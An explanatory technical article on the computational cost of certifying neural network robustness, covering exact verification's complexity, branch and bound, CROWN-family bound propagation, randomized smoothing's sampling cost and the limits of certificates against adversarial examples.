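# The cost of certifying neural networks: verification time and memory, and the sampling cost of randomized smoothing

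## What a robustness certificate promises and how its cost is counted

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reproduce the standard illustration, in which faint noise changes a network's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". They also describe a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recognizer transcribes as "Cancel my meeting".

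A robustness certificate guarantees that no alteration up to a stated size can change the network's answer on a given input. It can take minutes of computation, or thousands of runs of the network, because it covers every input in a region around the given one, while an ordinary test checks only a single input. The network needs one run to produce the answer itself.

### The property

Write $F(x)$ for the class that a network assigns to an input $x$, which is a list of numbers such as the color values of an image. The network is locally robust at $x$, with radius $r$, if

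$$\text{for every } x':\qquad \|x'-x\|_p \le r \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x')=F(x).$$

The bars denote the size of the change, and $p$ specifies the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm ($p=2$) is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The ℓ∞ norm ($p=\infty$) is the largest change to any single coordinate. The points that satisfy the inequality form a ball around $x$, round for ℓ2 and box-shaped for ℓ∞.

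These balls can be very small. Mangal and colleagues compare certified networks across image datasets using an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker can either change a single color value by 0.14 or change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image by about 0.0004 each, which is less than a tenth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

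### A network small enough to check by hand

A network computes its answer in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds up the results. In the networks that most verifiers handle, it then applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Here is a network with two inputs, one layer of two ReLU neurons and a single output score:

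$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+2x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2.$$

The answer is A when $s$ is positive and B when it is negative. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. For the input (3, 1), the forward pass gives $h_1=7$, $h_2=5$ and $s=2$, so the answer is A.

Certifying that answer requires showing that it holds throughout a region. Near (3, 1), both neurons receive positive numbers, so ReLU doesn't change them and the score simplifies to $x_1-x_2$. The nearest point where the answer stops being A is (2, 2). Reaching it changes each coordinate by 1, so the answer holds for every ℓ∞ radius below 1. The Euclidean length of the same move is √2, so the answer also holds for every ℓ2 radius below about 1.41. Because the radius depends on the norm, a radius quoted without its norm is not very informative.

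The argument was easy because neither neuron's input changed sign inside the ball. At an ℓ∞ radius above 5/3, the second neuron's input can be either negative or positive. The neuron is then called unstable, and a proof has to handle both cases. Each further unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and deciding the property exactly for ReLU networks in general is NP-complete.

A method that needs less computation tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, $h_1$ is at least 6.1 and $h_2$ is at most 5.9, so $s$ is at least 0.2 and the answer A is certain. At a radius of 0.5, the limits are 5.5 and 6.5, so the method can conclude only that $s$ is at least −1. It fails to certify the answer, even though the answer is stable, because it treats the neurons separately. $h_1$ is lowest when both inputs are low and $h_2$ is highest when both are high,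 which cannot happen at once.

That method is sound but not complete. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove an input robust, the input may still be robust.

Surviving an attack is a much weaker result than having a certificate. Researchers often test a network with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and report the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. As Mangal and colleagues point out, this share is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness, and a better attack can lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower limit that no future attack can reduce. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a sound method certifies at the chosen radius. In verification terms, a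 program that reports "robust" whenever its search finds no adversarial example is complete but not sound, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

### Three ways to get a certificate

Verification analyzes a trained network without changing it, with full access to its weights, and proves the property by checking every possible case or by computing limits as described above.

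Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each copy, and returns the most frequent class. The smoothed classifier is defined as the one that outputs the class the base classifier is most likely to return under noise. The certificate covers this smoothed classifier, not the base classifier run on its own.

The remaining approach is to build and train a Lipschitz network, whose output cannot change faster than a known rate. That rate and the gap between the network's top two scores then determine a certified radius.

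Verification and Lipschitz networks give deterministic guarantees, but smoothing, as the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, gives only probabilistic ones. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a competing Lipschitz design, states that smoothing's false certificate rate is usually below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would mean about ten false certificates in 10,000 certification attempts. *LipNeXt* describes that as unacceptable where security is critical. For many other uses, it is small compared with the network's ordinary error rate.

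### Counting the cost

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) count 2,000 passes per image for randomized smoothing on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and one pass for a Lipschitz network. Randomized smoothing uses 50 of its passes to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it. They also propose a substitute that bounds the error rate over many inputs instead of guaranteeing each one. This reduces the certification step from 1,950 passes to one, but choosing the answer still takes 50. The total therefore falls from 2,000 passes to 51, and this 39-fold reduction is the figure to use for planning.

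Dividing a verifier's running time by the time one forward pass takes on the same machine gives an equivalent number of passes. Mangal and colleagues, citing results from a 2021 verification competition, report that leading tools could take as long as five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small image network. If a pass on that machine took one millisecond, five minutes would equal 300,000 passes.

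The number of passes measures total computation rather than elapsed time. Smoothing's 2,000 passes are independent, so ten accelerators can finish them in roughly a tenth of the time for about the same total cost.

Peak memory, the largest amount of accelerator memory in use at any moment, has a hard limit. A job that needs more than the accelerator holds stops with an error unless somebody splits it up. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose main weight matrix takes up about 4 GB. Peak memory reached 26.8 GB when they computed guaranteed output bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs.

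It also matters when the bill arrives.

| Route | In training | Per audited input | Per live query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying an existing network | Nothing extra required | Up to minutes of computation | The same again, if the live input needs a certificate |
| Randomized smoothing | Usually training on noisy inputs | Thousands of passes | Dozens of passes for an answer, thousands with a certificate |
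| Lipschitz network | Special layers or training, then one computation of the rate | One pass | One pass |

A one-time audit of 10,000 test images, at 2,000 passes per image, takes 20 million passes. A service that certifies a million queries a day at the same rate takes two billion passes every day.

Auditors often save time by certifying fewer inputs. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically evaluate smoothing on 500 images, or 1% of the ImageNet validation set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, certified accuracy measured on 500 random images has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.4 points.

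A retrained network has to be certified again, because certificates for the old weights are not evidence about the new ones. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares models that differ only in the random seed used in training, and reports a standard deviation in certified robustness of up to 28.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### What a certificate leaves open

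A certificate covers one input, in one norm, up to one radius. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change nearly every color value by more than any usual radius allows, so an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certificate for the original does not cover the rotated image.

The proof also usually concerns an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, in single precision, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluated from left to right is 0. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behavior triggered by such details of the deployment environment, and misled every verifier they tested. Their experiment shows that "sound" in a verifier's documentation refers to the mathematical model, and that a buyer who receives a network from an untrusted party needs more than a proof about that model. Because the networks were malicious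 by design, the experiment does not show that networks built without malicious intent often fail this way.

Certifiers can also have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found one in a published certifier for Lipschitz-type networks. They took an ordinary digit classifier with no robustness training and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behavior essentially unchanged. The certifier then greatly underestimated the network's rate of change and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the certifier had passed as robust.

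### Does certified robustness mean security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in "Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security" that even a correct certificate may not amount to security. Their main argument is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, not whether the class is right. An attacker who pushes an input far enough into the wrong class produces an input that can also be certified. In the two-neuron network, for example, moving the input from (3, 1) to (1, 3) changes the score to −2. The answer is now B, and it holds for every ℓ∞ radius below 1, exactly as A did before.

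Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, had already made real image classifiers give wrong answers with large certified radii, using changes that were large but hard to see. Vo, Haq and colleagues have since tried to do the same to probabilistic certification in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*. Cullen and colleagues add that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" encourages more trust in the schemes than is justified. They also say that comparisons should include resources, time and parallelism.

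The best reply, from Mangal and colleagues, predates the position paper. They consider a system that tries to certify each input at radius $r$ as it arrives and declines to answer if it cannot. If an attacker has changed a clean input by at most $r$, the clean input lies within $r$ of the received one. A certificate for the received input therefore also covers the clean one, and both get the same answer. In the small network, let $r$ be 1.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker can move (3, 1) to (1.8, 2.2) and flip the answer to B, but that answer holds only for radii below 0.2, so the system declines.

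This is a theorem, and it answers the objection for attackers who stay within $r$ in the stated norm. Ghiasi and colleagues made changes too large for the theorem to cover, and they say that their attack does not invalidate the certificates. The dispute is therefore about whether real attackers will keep their changes small. Nobody can prove that they will, but Mangal and colleagues defend resistance to small changes as a minimal requirement for safety. Even inside the radius, the network may have misclassified the clean input, and an attacker can still force refusals by sending inputs that fail the check.

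The reply also requires the most computation, since every live query needs a fresh certificate. Mangal and colleagues judge sampling, constraint solving and linear relaxations too slow for that, and recommend Lipschitz networks, which several of them have helped to develop. An audit before deployment takes less computation but supports a weaker claim. If inputs with different correct labels lie at least $2r$ apart, and the correct label never changes within $r$ of an input, then no attacker limited to $r$ can push the network's average accuracy below its certified accuracy. But the operator can't use the audit to tell which answers an attacker has changed after deployment.

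## Exact verification and its worst-case growth

A complete verifier can handle a ReLU network by treating each unstable neuron as a switch that is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. With every switch fixed, the score is a linear function of the network's input, and each switch setting becomes a linear inequality, since "on" means that a weighted sum is at least zero. Finding the lowest score is then a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

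With $k$ unstable neurons, there are up to $2^k$ linear programs, one for each combination of settings. If each program takes one millisecond, solving them all takes about 17 minutes for 20 unstable neurons, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. If the network has more than two classes, the verifier has to compare the current answer with each other class.

### Branch and bound on three neurons

Here is a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one score:

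$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,x_1),\quad s=1+h_1+h_2-2h_3.$$

The answer is A when the score $s$ is positive. At the input (0, 0) the score is 1. The task is to certify A at an ℓ∞ radius of 1, so both inputs range from −1 to 1. All three neurons are unstable, which gives eight on/off combinations. Two of them contain only the point (0, 0). For example, $x_1$ cannot be positive while $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both off. The lowest score in each of the eight linear programs is 1, which proves the property.

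Branch and bound is meant to avoid checking most of that list. Before splitting a case, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower limit on the score. If the limit is positive, no combination in that case contains a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the case in two on another unstable neuron. If it finds an input with a negative score, it stops and reports a counterexample. The limits in the table come from a crude method that takes each remaining unstable neuron at its own worst value.

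| Case | Score | Lower limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | $1+h_1+h_2-2h_3$ | −1 | Split on $h_3$ |
| $h_3$ off | $1+h_1+h_2$ | 1 | Settled |
| $h_3$ on | $1-2x_1+h_1+h_2$ | −1 | Split on $h_1$ |
| $h_3$ on, $h_1$ off | $1-x_1-x_2$ | 1 | Settled |
| $h_3$ on, $h_1$ on | $1-x_1+x_2+h_2$ | −1 | Split on $h_2$ |
| $h_3$ on, $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | $1-x_1+x_2$ | 1 | Settled |
| All three on | $1$ | 1 | Settled |

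Switching $h_3$ off prunes four of the eight combinations. With $h_3$ on and $h_1$ off, $x_2$ is at most $-x_1$, so $x_1-x_2$ is at least zero. This means $h_2$ must be on, and the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

The search still computed seven limits, only one fewer than the eight linear programs. A tighter limit shortens the search much more. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so $h_1+h_2$ is at least $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$. This gives the case "$h_3$ on" a lower limit of 1, and the search ends after splitting once and computing three limits. Verifiers differ mainly in how they compute the limit for each case, and tighter limits usually take longer to compute.

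### Why some networks defeat every known method

Pruning is not reliable for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region produces a forbidden output. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP, a result few computer scientists expect.

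The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to find values that make the whole formula true. Katz and colleagues give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is $1-x$. A clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes

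$$y=1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

which is 0 if all three literals are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Take the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The input (0, 1, 0) makes every literal 0, so $y=0$. The input (1, 0, 1) makes every literal 1, and $y$ is still only 1. Without the ReLU it would be 3, and a clause with several true literals could make up for a false clause elsewhere. The network then adds up the clause values. The formula has a solution exactly when that sum can equal the number of clauses.

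The construction also has to exclude fractional inputs. If every input is ½, every literal is ½ and every clause gets the value 1, so any formula would seem to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added a gadget that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it lets through every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with

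$$\max(0,\,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,\,x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12,$$

which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also closed a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original argument proposes a counterexample and checks it by running the network, but never shows that a counterexample with a manageable number of digits exists. Sälzer and Lange propose the on-off settings instead and solve the resulting linear program, which always has a solution of manageable size if it has one at all.

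The theorem therefore stands, and it holds even for networks with a single hidden layer. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, Sälzer and Lange's construction uses $2n+m$ ReLU neurons. Its input region is the set of points with every coordinate between 0 and 1, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. The hardness thus applies to ordinary robustness queries as well as to unusual properties.

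Even approximating the size of the smallest adversarial change is hard. Let $r_0$ be that size and $r$ the radius that a method certifies, which may be smaller. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can keep the ratio $r_0/r$ within $(1-o(1))\ln n$ for every network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Here the size of a change is its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2.

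The proof does not cover the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and it concerns the worst network of each size. On small trained networks, Weng and colleagues' own fast algorithms certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact value and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method.

### Input dimension, depth and width

The worst case depends on which parts of the network can grow.

| Network | Worst-case difficulty |
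|---|---|
| One hidden layer of width $n$, fixed number $d$ of inputs | Polynomial, about $n^d$ regions to check |
| One hidden layer, any number of inputs | NP-complete |
| One input, any depth, width 1 | Polynomial |
| One input, any depth, width 2 or 3 | Open |
| One input, any depth, width 4 or more | NP-complete |

The $n^d$ in the first row comes from the number of regions into which the first hidden layer divides the input space. Each neuron in that layer switches where its weighted sum is zero. These points form a line when there are two inputs and a hyperplane when there are $d$. No neuron switches inside a region bounded by these hyperplanes, so verifying each region takes one linear program.

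Let $R(n,d)$ be the largest number of regions that $n$ hyperplanes can create. When somebody adds the last hyperplane, the other $n-1$ cut it into at most $R(n-1,d-1)$ pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. Hence

$$R(n,d)= R(n-1,d)+R(n-1,d-1)=\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}=O(n^d),$$

where $O(n^d)$ means at most a constant times $n^d$ when $d$ is fixed. Three lines in a plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. In the worked example, all three lines pass through (0, 0), which leaves six.

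With two inputs, 100 neurons create at most 5,051 regions, although they have about $10^{30}$ on-off combinations. With ten inputs, the limit is about 19 trillion. Once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the limit for $n$ neurons is $2^n$, so every on-off combination can occur.

Under standard assumptions, no method can keep $d$ out of the exponent of $n$, with a running time such as $2^d n^3$, even for one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They start with the problem of finding $k$ nodes, one of each color, that are all connected to each other in a graph whose nodes have $k$ colors. From the graph they build a network with only $k$ inputs. Its highest output is $k+k(k-1)/2$ if such a group exists, and at least 1 lower if not.

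A fast verification method for networks with few inputs would therefore find these groups quickly. That would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis holds, verification takes time $n^{\Omega(d)}$ in the worst case, or $n$ raised to a power at least proportional to $d$, so checking the regions one by one is close to the best possible method.

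Froese and colleagues prove similar limits for computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change. Lipschitz networks avoid that computation by design.

Depth also appears in the exponent. Each layer can split the regions from the previous layer again, so checking all the regions of a network with $L$ hidden layers takes about $n^{Ld}$ steps. Even with one input, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

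*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that narrow layers keep the verification of deep networks tractable only at width 1. At that width, each layer passes on a single number, and the output either never decreases or never increases as the input grows. A network with $L$ hidden layers then has at most $2L+2$ linear pieces, which a verifier can check one by one. At width 4, verification is NP-complete even when the network takes a single real input between 0 and 1.

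Proving this is difficult because a single number has to encode the values of all the variables in a 3-SAT formula. Bournez and colleagues write the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each true variable and 3 for each false one. The assignment (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Leaving out the digit 2 creates a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3. A ReLU network needs this gap to tell them apart because its output is a continuous function of its input.

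Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and the fractal gadget detects them by repeating one map:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}4x-1 & \text{if } \tfrac14\le x<\tfrac12,\\ 4x-3 & \text{if } \tfrac34\le x\le 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each application of $F$ removes a valid leading digit and moves the others forward. An invalid digit sends the value to 1, where it stays. After $n$ applications, the result is zero only for the $2^n$ valid codes. For example, 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, but 5/8 goes to 1 and stays there. The codes form a fractal, and two neurons per layer are enough to test for it because the same map works at every scale. $F$ is discontinuous, so the actual network replaces its jumps with steep ramps. The ramps create some false zeros, which a filter converts to valid codes.

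Later layers read the digits and check the clauses one at a time. In each layer, two neurons do the arithmetic, one stores a value that the arithmetic isn't using, and one carries the gadget's result to the end. The final output can be zero only if the formula has a solution.

These networks are very different from trained ones. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the ramps are $4^{-2462}$ wide, which is far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent. The theorem rules out a method that is fast on every narrow network with exact weights, but it is weak evidence about trained and deployed narrow networks.

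*Iterated Narrow Networks*, a November 2026 sequel by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, considers a width-4 network that repeatedly receives its own output as input. Deciding whether the network can reach a given set of states within $T$ steps is NP-complete if the size of the problem grows in proportion to $T$. If $T$ is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. These results matter for verifying a controller over many steps instead of a single decision.

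### ACAS Xu, from days to under two minutes

Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, five possible advisories and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. These neurons have about $2\times10^{90}$ on-off combinations.

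Katz and colleagues tried Gurobi, a general-purpose optimization program, on eight simple properties of these networks, with a limit of four hours each. It solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, only the five that timed out required splitting cases. Reluplex, their own solver, adjusts the values of a neuron that violates the ReLU rule and splits on it only after five such repairs. It solved all eight properties, the slowest in 93 seconds.

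Harder properties took Reluplex much longer. The slowest one it completed on a single network took 50 hours and 548,496 splits, and another timed out. That is close to $2^{19}$, about as many splits as a full enumeration of 19 neurons would need. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds fixed all the others.

The radius had a large effect as well. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness at five ℓ∞ radii, in these times:

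| Radius | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

A radius ten times as large took about 2,400 times as long.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex once needed 50 hours for a single property, more than a thousand times that limit. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since entrants could choose a machine with a graphics processor or one with 64 virtual processors. The algorithms have also improved, and many tools now bound large batches of cases at once.

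Several tools split the ranges of the inputs instead of the neurons. PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and neurons in larger networks. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 boxes, while doing the same for a 224-by-224 color image would produce $2^{150{,}528}$. The ACAS Xu results are therefore good evidence for small controllers with a few inputs, but much weaker evidence for image classifiers.

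### Before and during a run

It helps to count the unstable neurons before starting an exact verifier. One round of bound propagation at the intended radius gives lower and upper bounds on every neuron's input, and the count includes each neuron whose bounds have opposite signs. The count is never too low, but it can be too high because the bounds are often loose, especially in later layers. It is worth repeating the count for a few dozen inputs and several radii, since the number usually rises quickly with the radius.

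With 20 unstable neurons or fewer, full enumeration needs at most about a million linear programs per rival class, so the auditor can calculate the maximum running time in advance. With a few hundred, $2^k$ is too large to be a useful estimate. The ACAS Xu runs finished despite a bound that large, while Gurobi timed out on the same networks. Testing the verifier on a sample of the actual inputs, with a short time limit, predicts the running time much better.

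While the verifier runs, the most useful figure is the number of open cases, meaning those that it has created but neither settled nor split. Each split replaces one open case with two, so

$$\text{open cases}=1+\text{splits}-\text{settled cases}.$$

The number of open cases falls only while the verifier settles more than half of the new ones. In a run that is unlikely to finish, the number keeps growing, and memory use grows with it. The smallest lower bound among the open cases stays below zero and barely rises, and the verifier finds no counterexample.

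Some verifiers follow one branch to its end before starting the next. Their list of open cases stays short even when the run has no realistic chance of finishing, so the auditor has to measure progress by the share of the search tree that has been closed. A case settled after $j$ splits closes a share of $2^{-j}$. In the three-neuron example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. If a run has closed 1% of its tree after an hour, it may need about 100 hours in total, but this estimate is rough because some branches are much harder than others.

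If verification reaches the time limit, the input counts as uncertified, but the auditor can try again with a smaller radius. For the ACAS Xu input in the table above, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the time from four hours to 22 minutes, but the certificate covers only the smaller radius.

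## Estimating the time, memory and looseness of bound propagation

Branch and bound gets the lower limit for each case from bound propagation, which also works as a verifier on its own, without splitting. Used this way, it either certifies the input or returns "unknown", and an auditor can estimate its time and memory from the layer sizes. The looseness of its bounds depends on the weights and the radius, so the auditor has to measure it on the actual network.

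### From intervals to adjustable lines

Interval propagation is the simplest version. It starts with the lowest and highest value of every input coordinate and computes the same two limits for each layer in turn. If a layer computes $y=Wx+b$, and every coordinate of $x$ lies between those of $l$ and $u$, the limits on $y$ are

$$l_y=W^+l+W^-u+b,\qquad u_y=W^+u+W^-l+b.$$

Here $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A negative weight gives its lowest result when its input is highest, so the lower limit multiplies $W^-$ by $u$. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

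This method gave a lower limit of −1 on $s=h_1-h_2$ for the two-neuron network within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 around (3, 1), where the true minimum is 1.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which expresses the score's limits in terms of the network's inputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines. If the neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, then

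$$\lambda z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

A stable neuron is already linear and needs no approximation. To get a lower limit on the score, CROWN works backward:

1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line.
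3. Substitute the layer's formula for $z$, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function $a\cdot x+c$ that never exceeds the score. Its lowest value within radius $r$ of $x_0$ has a closed form:

$$a\cdot x_0+c-r\,\|a\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For an ℓ∞ ball, $\|a\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and for an ℓ2 ball it is their Euclidean length. Both neurons in the two-neuron network are stable at radius 0.5, so CROWN reduces the score to $x_1-x_2$ and computes the exact lower bound, $2-0.5\times2=1$.

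The three-neuron network from the branch-and-bound example, with $s=1+h_1+h_2-2h_3$, is harder, because all its neurons are unstable at radius 1 around (0, 0). The upper line for $h_3$ is $(x_1+1)/2$. With slopes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the lower lines of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the substitution gives

$$s\;\ge\;(\lambda_1+\lambda_2-1)\,x_1+(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,x_2.$$

CROWN sets each slope in advance by a simple rule, usually to 0 or 1. In this network, every combination of 0 and 1 gives a lower limit of −1, no better than intervals. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the limit. The best slopes here are ½ and ½, which give a limit of 0. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound limit, so α-CROWN can stop early.

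β-CROWN adds case splitting. Suppose that a case requires a neuron's input $z$ to be at least zero. For any $\beta\ge0$, subtracting $\beta z$ from the score can only lower it in that case, so a lower limit on the result is also a lower limit on the score. If the score is simply $z$, for example, and $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, ignoring the split gives −1, while $\beta=1$ gives the exact minimum of 0. Gradient ascent adjusts $\beta$ along with the slopes. This replaces the linear program for each case with matrix products, and an accelerator can bound thousands of cases at once.

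| Method | Lower limit at radius 1 | ℓ∞ radii at which it certifies A |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | Below ½ |
| CROWN with slopes of 0 or 1 | −1 | Below ½ |
| α-CROWN | 0 | Below 1 |
| β-CROWN after splitting on $h_3$ | 1 | All |

The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers among the architectures the tool supports. For smaller networks, it can also pass its ranges to an exact optimization program. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its developers have added a step that uses each split to tighten the ranges of other neurons, which can greatly reduce the number of cases.

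### Counting the operations

A forward pass through $m$ layers of $n$ neurons takes about $mn^2$ multiplications, because each layer multiplies an $n\times n$ matrix by a list of $n$ numbers. Interval propagation needs two such products per layer, one for the midpoints of the ranges and one for their half-widths, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

CROWN's final bound is also cheap. It takes a single row of coefficients back through the network, at about $mn^2$ multiplications per rival class. The expensive part comes earlier. CROWN cannot draw a neuron's lines without the range of that neuron's input, and it computes each range with the same backward procedure. The coefficients for all $n$ neurons of layer $k$ form an $n\times n$ matrix, and taking that matrix back through $k$ layers costs about $kn^3$. Lower and upper limits need separate matrices, so the total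 is

$$2\,(1+2+\dots+m)\,n^3=m(m+1)\,n^3\approx m^2n^3.$$

This is about $mn$ times the computation of a forward pass. Doubling the width multiplies the computation by four for a forward pass and by eight for CROWN. The table shows the totals for ten layers, assuming an accelerator that performs 10 trillion multiplications per second with no delays in loading data, so real runs take longer.

| Width | Forward pass | CROWN with all ranges | One coefficient matrix |
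|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 0.01 seconds | 4 MB |
| 10,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 seconds | 400 MB |
| 100,000 | 10 milliseconds | 2.8 hours | 40 GB |

A verifier can save time by running interval propagation first and computing CROWN ranges only for the neurons that remain unstable. The final bound stays the same, because a stable neuron's exact range doesn't affect it. If a tenth of the neurons in each layer remain unstable, the computation falls to about a tenth. Zhang and colleagues' original program took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. It certified radii up to 26% larger than those from Weng and colleagues' fast algorithm, which forces both lines to have the same slope.

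Each gradient step in α-CROWN computes the bounds and their gradient, which takes roughly three times as long as computing the bounds alone. A hundred steps therefore take about as long as 300 CROWN runs if the verifier also optimizes the range of every neuron. They take far less time if it keeps those ranges fixed and adjusts only the slopes for the final score. β-CROWN repeats the optimization for every batch of cases, so nobody can predict its total time from the layer sizes.

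### Where memory runs out

Coefficient matrices can exhaust memory long before time becomes a problem. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, takes a 224-by-224 color image, or 150,528 values, and its first feature map has 802,816 neurons. A full matrix from one to the other, at 4 bytes per number, would take

$$802{,}816\times150{,}528\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx483\ \text{GB}.$$

Nearly all the matrix's entries are zero because the first layer is a convolution, in which each neuron depends only on a 7-by-7 window of the image, or 147 values. Storing only the entries for those values takes 0.47 GB. But the windows grow with depth. At the end of the first of ResNet-50's four stages, there are again 802,816 neurons, but each depends on a 35-by-35 window, and the compact matrix takes 11.8 GB. By the end of the third stage, the window is wider than the image and the compact format saves little.

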